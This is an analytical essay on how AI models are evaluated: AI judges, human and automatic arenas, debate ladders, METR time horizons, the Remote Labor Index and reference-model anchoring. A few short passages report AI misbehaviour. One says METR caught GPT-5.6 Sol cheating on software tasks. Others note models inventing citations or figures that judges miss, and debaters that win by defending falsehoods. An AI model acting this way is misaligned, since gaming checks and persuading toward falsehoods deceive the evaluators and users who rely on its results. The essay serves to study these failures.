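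AI judges can also miss false claims that look well supported. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, the rubric judge sees the finished document but not the files it cites. Artificial Analysis instructs the judge not to fail an item just because it can't check a source, and to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". That's reasonable for a judge without the files, but an invented citation can meet all three criteria.

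In Harvey's studies, human experts named hallucinations, meaning made-up or contradicted facts, as a main reason to prefer one of two otherwise thorough legal answers. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check to the legal benchmark. One model lists possible false claims and the evidence against them, and a second model re-examines each one. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The check compares the document only with the case files, so it wouldn't catch a misstatement of the law.

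### Questions the judge can't answer

AI judges have trouble grading answers to questions they can't answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can struggle on these questions even when it agrees well with human annotators overall.

An average can conceal this. Suppose a judge can solve 80% of the questions in a test and gives the right verdict on 95% of those, but on only 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 87%. But if two strong models both solve every question the judge can solve, they differ only on the rest, where the judge is nearly guessing.

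Frick and colleagues tested AI judges on questions whose answers a program can check. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5, the strongest chat model they tried as a judge, picked the right answer in 86% of pairs on competition mathematics, 63% on very hard science questions and 54% on programming. The mathematics score came from a prompt that had the judge write its own answer first, and it fell to 63% with a different prompt.

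Today's judges are far better than Claude 3.5 at all of these subjects, but evaluators also use them to grade much harder work. A judge is still poorly suited to grading models stronger than itself, and leaderboard operators use judges this way whenever a new model comes out.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with human annotators better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references. Having experts write answers can therefore help more than using a better judge. This works best when a question has one right answer. For the hypotheses that Zhong and colleagues collected, a good answer might be one that no expert had thought of.

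### Using one arena to validate another

Expert verdicts are expensive, so builders of automatic arenas often compare their rankings with votes from a human arena instead. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report. Its examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, collects linked web pages, uses them to write questions and a checklist, and compares two agents' reports. If neither agent wins clearly, the examiner asks harder questions.

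The resulting ranking of six agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes on Search Arena, which compares models that use web search. Gao and colleagues call their system a reliable alternative to human judging. These are the scores behind the claim:

| Agent | Search Arena | DR-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Search | 1201 | 1084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Grounding | 1142 | 1054 |
| o3 Search | 1139 | 1041 |
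| Grok 4 Search | 1138 | 958 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 Search | 1130 | 921 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 1125 | 942 |

Five of the six agents are within 17 points of each other on Search Arena, so the best of the five would win about 52 of 100 battles against the worst. A few hundred more votes might change their order. The gaps between agents also differ across the two arenas. The third and fourth agents are 1 point apart on Search Arena and 83 points apart in DR-Arena. The ordinary correlation between the scores, which takes the size of the gaps into account, is 0.74.

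The match in order is probably not luck. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six agents come as close to Search Arena's, so a random ranking would do this well about once in 120 tries. The two rankings seem to reflect something in common, but we can't tell from the correlation whether it is the quality of the research or a style that both voters and the examiner rate highly. Gao and colleagues also chose their examiner because it led the text arena, so human votes helped to select the examiner as well as to validate it.

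The paper's treatment of disagreements makes matters worse. The rankings differ on Claude and Perplexity, and the paper suggests that voters missed invented numbers because Claude writes well, while the examiner, which had the source pages, penalised those numbers. That's quite plausible, and a judge with the sources may well be more reliable than a hurried voter, but then the votes are not a sound standard. If the paper treats agreement with voters as evidence for the system and blames the voters for any disagreement, no result could count against the system.

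The same table of correlations in Gao and colleagues' paper shows a rank correlation of −0.90 between a FutureSearch research benchmark and the votes. They treat this as a weakness of the benchmark, but it could equally be a weakness of the votes. Only someone who checks the reports can settle which it is.

### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, uses AI judges to grade work that OpenAI designed for human experts to grade. According to Epoch AI, a specialist in the original GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GDPval-AA takes 220 of these tasks, such as drawing up a stage plan for a touring band, and compares models with each other. Each model can run code and search the web, and submits finished files. An AI judge reads the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions, and picks which submission is better.

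The first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version, 2.1, draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Its reference point is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, with a score fixed at 1600.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) still used human performance as the reference point in version 2, setting it at 1000. Claude Fable 5 came first with 1818. Taken literally, a lead of 818 points means that Fable 5's work would beat the human work in 99 of 100 comparisons. AI judges made the comparisons, so the result doesn't measure professionals' opinions.

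That figure also depends heavily on the formula. The current version mostly pairs models with similar ratings, and if version 2 did the same, Fable 5's work was rarely compared directly with the human work. With DeepSeek's model as the reference point, scores are no longer meant to show how far a model is from a human professional.

Version 2.1 also changed the fit to Crowd-BT, a form of Bradley–Terry that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, a judge of quality η reports the true preference with probability η and the reverse otherwise:

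$$P(\text{judge picks } A) = \eta\,P(A \text{ beats } B) + (1-\eta)\,P(B \text{ beats } A)$$

If A wins 74% of the verdicts and η is 0.9, the model estimates that A is actually better 80% of the time, which raises A's lead from 182 points to 241. This corrects for random mistakes. But Artificial Analysis estimates the judges' quality from past GDPval-AA judgements, which also came from AI judges, so a preference they all share would look like reliability.

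A bias in one judge could also affect which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 ± 26 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second at 1857 ± 25. Suppose that Claude Opus 5, which judges about a third of the comparisons, picked Claude Opus 5.5's work 60% of the time when the two submissions were equally good. Claude Opus 5.5 would then win 53% of all such comparisons, a lead of 23 points. That is larger than the 9-point gap between first and second place, though there is no evidence that Claude Opus 5 has this bias.

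Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 on GDPval-AA, 36 points behind Opus 5.5, a gap within the combined margin of error. On Arena's agent leaderboard, which draws on users' behaviour, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of Opus 5.5. The tasks and effort settings differ, so each ranking may be accurate for its own kind of work. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA but removed it from its main intelligence index in version 5.0.

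### Debate ladders

In a debate, unlike in a comparison of two separate answers, each model has a reason to point out the other's mistakes to the judge. Whether this makes the ranking more accurate depends on what the models debate and what the judge can check.

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, had nine models debate 25 open questions, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. GPT-4 judged the four-round debates, and a model had to win in both roles to win a question. The final ranking ordered only 3 of the 36 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena's June 2024 ranking.

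GPT-4 was both judge and debater, and it won easily. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the result, because one weaker model still lost to GPT-4 by 21 questions to none when Llama 3 70B judged the weaker model's debates. Three student volunteers read 50 debates between two versions of Llama 2 and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81% of the time.

This is decent evidence that people and AI judges find the same debaters convincing, but it doesn't show that those debaters are right, because the questions have no agreed answers and the students had only the text of the debate to go on. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for its main reasons, clarity and coherence came up most. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may reward models for seeming factual even when they aren't. They argue that people want persuasiveness from an everyday chatbot, but someone asking about a drug interaction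 also needs the answer to be correct.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested directly whether debate helps judges find the right answer. Each question was about a long story and had one right and one wrong answer. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers before a judge that hadn't, either a weaker model or a person. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges found the right answer 76% of the time with the debates and 48% without them, while people found it 88% and 60% of the time.

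They also measured how often debaters won and made some of them more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. As the debaters became better at winning, judges reached the right answer more often, even though the models were optimised for persuasion and not for truth. By contrast, in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, where nobody argued the other side, training on human approval made people accept more wrong answers.

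Persuasion helps the truth only if it helps the debater with the right answer more. Let a be the share of debates a model wins when it defends the right answer, and b the share it wins when it defends the wrong one. If it plays both roles equally often,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{a+b}{2} \qquad \text{judge's accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

Here are two invented models:

| | Wins with the right answer | Wins with the wrong answer | Win rate | Judge's accuracy |
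|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Model Y | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Y is far ahead on the ladder only because it is better at defending falsehoods, and judges who listen to its debates are wrong twice as often. Readers can't see this if the evaluator publishes only total wins.

Cao and Zhao's ladder adds up wins in this way. When they trained a Llama 3.1 model on the test questions, its accuracy on the test rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates. Memorised answers evidently don't help much when an opponent asks for reasons. A debate ladder may therefore be a good way to catch a model that has seen the test, even if it doesn't rank models by how truthful they are.

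Debate wins are most likely to show which side is right when the question has a right answer, both sides know the material, and the judge can check the evidence, as with Khan and colleagues' verified quotations. On contested opinions, or in fields where the judge can't tell a real source from an invented one, wins mostly measure persuasiveness. Evaluators can check whether wins reflect truth or persuasiveness by using questions with known answers and publishing each model's wins separately for the right and the wrong side.

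## Choosing the human measure to anchor to

To tie a leaderboard to human performance, an evaluator needs a record of what people can do, or of what they accept and use. These records range from timed exercises to the output of real teams. The records closest to real use tend to be the slowest and most expensive to collect, and they make it hardest to tell how much of a result comes from the model.

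### How long a task takes a person

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

$$\text{odds of success} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^b$$

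Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has even odds (50%) of succeeding on a 12-hour task and odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a 3-hour task. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be minutes. Unlike a score in points, it doesn't change when a new model is added to the list.

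*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, so a task looks shorter than it is if the slower people give up. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

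Human times are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for new models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. When METR (2026) extended the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The obvious reason is cost, since timing three people on each of those 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours of skilled work.

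If a model fails very few of the tasks, its horizon is also hard to estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The same month, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had affected older models less.

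Equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for a model either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

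Buyers who need reliable work may prefer the 80% horizon, but METR doesn't measure it separately. It comes from a fitted curve with only two parameters, so a few unexpected successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve and make the model look less reliable on short tasks, even if it does them as well as before. METR (2026) warned that better results on very hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon.

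### Blind comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to ordinary office work. Specialists compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. If the model wins as often as it loses, the specialists judge it to be as good as the professional, so the scale has a natural human reference point.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described models' results as already near human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration.

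The main drawback is the time this takes specialists, who have to read both submissions closely and give new verdicts for every new model. OpenAI's automatic grader saves time, but OpenAI calls it "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

GDPval is limited as an anchor because winning a comparison doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. Someone has already written the brief and gathered the files, which is often a large part of the work. Specialists also judge the model's work only as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, so a model can win or tie even if a client would send both submissions back. A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. A model that writes better accounting reports than a professional 60% of the time would still be unfit for the job if it invented figures in the rest.

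### Acceptance of paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already done. Each of its 240 projects has the original brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

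An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 6 of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%.

Nearly every project failed, so the automation rate couldn't separate the agents well. Evaluators therefore also compared the agents with each other, and Mazeika and colleagues converted the results into scores on a scale that fixes the human work at 1000. They placed the human work on this scale by treating an agent's automation rate as its chance of beating or tying with a human. An agent that scores 1000 should match or beat the professional on half the projects.

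It's easy to test whether the gap to 1000 really means what the formula implies. The last column here gives the automation rate that the usual win-probability formula predicts from each score:

| Agent | Score | Actual automation rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% | 3.3% |

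The predictions are two to four times too high, probably because the same scores also have to fit the comparisons between agents, where evaluators often had to choose the less bad of two failures. Fixing the human work at 1000 gives the scale a reference point, but the automation rate is a more direct measure of how often a client would accept the work.

That rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is 38 of the 240 projects. With a sample that size, sampling error alone leaves a margin of about 5 percentage points on the Fable 5 figure. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from a better setup, with professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises the work before delivery.

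Human evaluation makes the index expensive to run. One verdict takes an evaluator 11.4 minutes on average, so three verdicts on every project add up to about 137 hours per model. The center also allowed up to $150 per project for running Fable 5, or up to $36,000 for the full set.

The center tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. It tuned the judge until its acceptance rate matched the human rate for four earlier models. The judge ranked the newer models correctly but accepted far too much of their work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

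The human verdicts also have limits. The evaluators are playing the client and aren't spending their own money. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable, but nearly everything fails, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. It matters more now whether evaluators agree about the work that some of them accept, and the overall rate doesn't measure this.

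The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. On the jobs it includes, models don't do worse on projects that took people longer. They fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. Time horizons may therefore work for software, but an evaluator shouldn't assume they carry over to design or video.

### Effects in use

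A program can pass every test and still be one that nobody wants to maintain. When the people who run a software project decide whether to merge a change (accept it into the project), they also care about readability, documentation and how well the change fits the rest of the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. An evaluator who anchors to tests will therefore overstate how much of the code a team could use.

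Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a similar standard to its own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do tasks such as designing charts and planning experiments, and graded the work by the standards for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the next versions didn't meet the standard either, although they led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

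Epoch's staff know exactly what they need, which makes them better judges than people playing a client. The drawback is that the test has only 11 tasks, all from one unusual employer (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for finding out what is still hard, but it hides progress. Adding a twelfth task with equal weight and a score of 100% would raise the average from 65% to about 68%.

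The most direct measure is how much more people get done with one model than with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a model fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

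These two models were practically tied in the text arena. The pilot covered only one task, which suits a strong coding model, so 1.8 doesn't describe how the models compare in general. But random assignment rules out the explanation that better researchers chose the better model, and the program's running time can be measured without subjective judgment.

Evaluators can't calculate how much a model speeds people up from its time horizon alone. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and the person does the task by hand whenever the model fails. If prompting and checking take half an hour, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If prompting and checking take two hours, the average is four hours and the model saves no time. METR made this point in January, and said that measuring the time people spend on prompting, waiting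 and checking would require data such as screen recordings.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates were converted from index scores rather than measured by METR, and the companies' tasks were different and messier. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can be given at work.

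The broadest measure is the actual output of whole firms or teams of developers. It captures what narrower tests miss, including the time people spend fixing a model's mistakes. But it is a poor way to rank models and will rarely distinguish two similar ones, because firms often reorganise their work when they adopt a new model, and most use several. Counts of code changes can also rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Output is better suited to supporting claims about AI's effect on a business, especially if a lottery decides which teams get the model first.

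### Placing people on the models' scale

Another approach is to enter people on a leaderboard as if they were models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and sorted them into tiers, such as "average human" and "domain expert".

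With all 38 benchmarks included, average people scored above domain experts on the index because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but were hard for models, and this raised their index score a lot. Skilled people from other fields had mostly taken specialist exams. They got 22% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice science exam on which random guessing would get about 25%.

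A single axis requires people and models to find the same tests hard, but they don't. After the lab removed the eight benchmarks with the worst mismatch, the tiers were in a sensible order, with domain experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But ordinary people had done well on those eight and models had struggled, so removing them also removed much of the evidence that people are still better at some things.

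In the summer of 2026 the lab fitted nine human tiers on four axes instead. Each test-taker has four abilities θ, and each benchmark has four weights a, a difficulty d and a score g that guessing would earn:

$$\text{expected score} = g + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)}}$$

Under this formula, a person can be ahead of a model on one ability and behind on another. The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that count most toward it: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long computer tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests).

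The main problem is missing data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced different axes. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and nudged each new model's estimates above its predecessor's. This means the order of the human tiers is partly assumed.

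Even then, the ten runs differed on how the models compared with humans. In six, the best models had probably passed average humans on fluid intelligence and were about level with skilled generalists on agentic work. In the other four, the models were still behind average humans on fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier on agentic work. Both results fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

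Some of the human scores are also strange. The figure for skilled generalists on a hard mathematics test comes from one computer science student. For expert committees in finance and law, the lab used the rate at which experts agreed with each other, 79.6%, instead of a measure of how well they did. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scores above every human tier. The lab sensibly attributes this to the breadth of what models remember rather than to their ability to do science.

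Until someone gives the same people a wide range of tests, these human tiers are useful mainly as rough landmarks, so an evaluator shouldn't fix a scale to them.

With scales based on task demands, not every test needs a human score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating how much reasoning, knowledge of a given field or other ability a question demands. A language model rates each question on each scale. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time, much as its time horizon is the task length at which it does. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models and 63 tasks, and used the demand levels to predict success on new questions.

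A written description defines each level, so its meaning doesn't shift when better models appear, and evaluators can add harder questions at the top. But an AI rater assigns the levels, and a different rater could assign different ones. The scales also describe what a question requires, not whether anybody would use the answer. Evaluators can use them to explain why a model fails at a job, but still need separate evidence that it does the job.

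### When people are no longer good enough

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. At that point, comparisons with people no longer separate models reliably. If a model beats the professional on 218 of 220 tasks, the formula puts it 815 points ahead. One more win would increase its lead by 121 points, to 936. Hiring better people delays the problem for a while, but top experts are scarce and expensive.

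People can also become unable to grade models' work, but usually only after they can no longer match it, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it. A proof that took months to find may take a day to read. Graders still need enough time to check, though, and the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index were asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project.

Checkable answers can still anchor a score when no person could have produced them. A computer can verify a proof in a formal language or time a program, whoever wrote it. In Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, the scale runs from a working baseline to the best possible result on each of 45 tasks in AI research:

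$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline solves 11% of the problems and an agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and a perfect score, or 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap. This scale doesn't cap scores at human performance, but it also has no human reference point, so we can't tell from 29.7% whether a good researcher would have closed 10% of the gap or 60%. On some tasks, a perfect result, such as zero error, may also be unattainable.

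Models can also cheat on automatic checks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Someone still has to look at how a model got its result, at least in a sample of cases.

Where no automatic check exists, evaluators can use real outcomes instead, such as whether a forecast comes true or a repaired server stays up. Outcomes take time, and because they involve luck, an evaluator needs many of them. Speed-up experiments like METR's also stay useful for a while after a model becomes far better than its user at a task, because the amount of time it saves the user can still vary.

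Human baselines are still useful for some tasks. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator can keep comparing models with people on work like this and switch to checkable answers for code and mathematics.

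### Matching the measure to the claim

The choice of measure should follow from what the score is meant to support. A workable rule is to write the claim down, ask what result would show it to be false, and use the cheapest measure that could produce that result. For example:

| Claim | Measure that could prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| Our users like A's answers better than B's | Blind votes by those users |
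| A's reports are as good as a professional's | Blind comparison by specialists |
| A can do freelance projects on its own | Share of projects a client would accept |
| A can handle longer software tasks than B | Time horizons on the same tasks |
| Our staff work faster with A than with B | Random assignment of staff to A or B |
| A can solve problems that no person has solved | Checkable answers to open problems |

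If no affordable measure could prove the claim wrong, the evaluator should make a narrower claim. The Remote Labor Index, for example, supports the claim that Fable 5 completed about 16% of 240 freelance projects to a standard that evaluators thought a client would accept. Because the index leaves out team projects and jobs that require talking to the client, it doesn't show that Fable 5 can do 16% of all remote work.

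## Fixing the scale with reference models

Evaluators can't repeat most of these human measures every time a company releases a model. Between those measurements, they need a relative score that at least keeps its meaning. The simplest way to get one is to pick a model that will never change, assign it a fixed score, and measure every other score relative to it. Chess has no players whose skill never changes, which is one reason its organisers have had to reset ratings.

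The evaluator first fits the scores with any zero, then adds one constant to all of them:

$$R_i^{\text{published}} = R_i + (\text{decreed score} - R_{\text{reference}})$$

If the fit gives the reference model a score of 950 and its assigned score is 1000, every model's score rises by 50 points. This fixes the scale's zero point without changing the models' order or the gaps between their scores.

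### Arena's pegs

LMSYS's early ranking code set the score of llama-13b, a small model that Meta released in 2023, to 800, but only if the model appeared in the data. BigCode, an open research project on programming models, copied this conditional step into its own arena's *elo calculation* script. If someone drops old battles and this removes llama-13b from the data, the code still runs without an error, but every score shifts.

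Later the reference model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weights model from Mistral, fixed at 1114. Two of Arena's category lists from that period show it at exactly 1114 with a margin of zero, while the other models have ordinary margins. Since 1114 isn't a round number, LMSYS presumably kept the score Mixtral already had so that the published scores wouldn't jump.

Arena seems to have since stopped fixing Mixtral's score at this value. In other copies of one of those lists, Mixtral has the same 8,600 votes but scores of 1052 ± 7 and 1044 ± 7. Two other old Mistral models fell with it and kept their leads of about 64 and 50 points, so the scale's zero point moved without changing the models' relative standing. LMArena named no reference model when it announced its Arena-Rank code, and it isn't clear what now fixes the text scale.

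Changing the reference model affects comparisons over long periods. In the notes to its *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, Arena says that the average score of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The improvement is probably real and large, but the reference model changed at least once during that period, so the exact size of the increase depends on how well the old and new scales were joined.

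Giving the reference model the same rating in every category can also mislead readers into comparing another model's ratings across categories. With Mixtral fixed at 1114 in two categories, Mistral Large scored 1178 in one and 1170 in the other. It led Mixtral by 64 points in the first and 56 in the second, but we can't tell from this which kind of request Mistral Large handles better, because Mixtral may be weaker in the first category. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) lists the inability to compare a model's ratings meaningfully across tasks among the main limits of current rating systems.

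### How scores move with a peg in place

A peg stops the whole list from sliding, but other models can still move relative to it for reasons unrelated to their quality.

If the evaluator uses Elo updates, a model's score also depends on the order of its battles. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 20, and A wins the first ten of their twenty battles and loses the last ten. A ends 68 points behind B. If A had lost the first ten and won the last ten, it would have ended 68 points ahead. Shifting both scores to put B, the reference, at 1000 gives A either 932 or 1068 from the same ten wins and ten losses. A Bradley–Terry refit ignores the order and gives A 1000.

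The effect also appears in real data from Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, bryanyzhu describes a demonstration in which running the battles in reverse order shifted the Elo scores substantially, whereas refitting all the battles mostly keeps the same ranking. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that sequential scores never settle on the models' true strengths, however many battles are added, while refitted scores do, provided that true strengths exist.

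Refitting the same data can change scores slightly. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, eduagarcia reported that the public leaderboard and LMSYS's notebook gave slightly different scores. The reply attributed this to numerical error in the fitting, since the data and settings were identical. Evaluators can ignore differences this small, but should know they occur before looking for a deeper cause.

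The proviso about true strengths is more serious. Results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no set of scores can match all the results. Suppose each model wins 64 of 100 battles against the one it beats, and B is the reference model, fixed at 1000. Before C is added, the only battles are between A and B, so A scores 1100. Afterward, every model has won 100 of its 200 battles, so the fit gives all three a score of 1000. A has lost 100 points even though neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B 64 times in 100.

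The weight of each pair matters as well. If C is new and popular, the site may show it three times as often:

| Battles in the fit | A's score, with B fixed at 1000 |
|---|---|
| A against B only | 1100 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1000 |
| C's battles three times as often | 921 |

In the last row, A is 79 points behind a model that it usually beats. Arena tries to prevent this by giving less weight to pairs that meet often. Its policy states that scores therefore "remain unbiased" however the site picks its pairs. That holds if each model has a single true strength. But when models beat each other in a circle, the scores depend on the weights, and weighting all pairs equally is just one reasonable choice. Reweighting also can't protect A's score when C joins, because C's arrival changes which models play rather than how often they meet. Nor can it supply battles between models that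 were never on the site together.

Scores on a real leaderboard won't usually jump by 100 points, because one awkward opponent among hundreds of models has little effect. The danger is a whole family of new models with the same strengths, which would lower the score of every older model that is weak against those strengths.

Retiring models shrinks the pool further. Arena may withdraw a model from battles when its developers shut it down, release a successor, or offer something cheaper and better. It keeps the old battles in the calculation, and since August 2025 it has also included battles against unlisted models in its published vote counts. Keeping the old battles is right because, in the example, deleting C's votes would raise A's score by 100 points.

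A retired model gets no new votes. If users in 2026 are harsher about made-up citations than users in 2024 were, the votes on a model retired in 2024 won't reflect that. When the retired model is also the reference that fixes the scale, new models are linked to it only through a chain of comparisons between intermediate models, and its fixed score depends on the preferences of people who voted years ago.

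### Why middling models make better opponents

Some evaluators use a reference model for more than setting the zero point of the scale. They compare every other model only with the reference, because this requires far fewer comparisons. With 22 models, it reduces the number of pairs from 231 to 21. However, all the results then depend on one opponent, and the choice of opponent can change the ranking.

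In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of reference model affects the ranking. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons. From each judge's comparisons, they worked out the ranking that each model would have produced as the only reference, then checked it against that judge's all-pairs ranking and Arena's human ranking.

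The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst reference with every judge. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.20 when o3 was the reference and about 0.50 with the best reference. These correlations mean that 60% of model pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking with o3, and about 75% with the best reference. Across the five judges, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst reference than with the best.

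These figures compare the best of 22 references with the worst, so they overstate the loss an evaluator should expect. Compared with the average reference, the loss from using o3 was between 0.09 and 0.21. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent. For the judge DeepSeek-V3, one table implies a loss of 0.19 and another implies 0.26.

Even the all-pairs rankings correlated with the human ranking at only 0.33 to 0.51, so a good reference model can't make a judge's verdicts match people's preferences.

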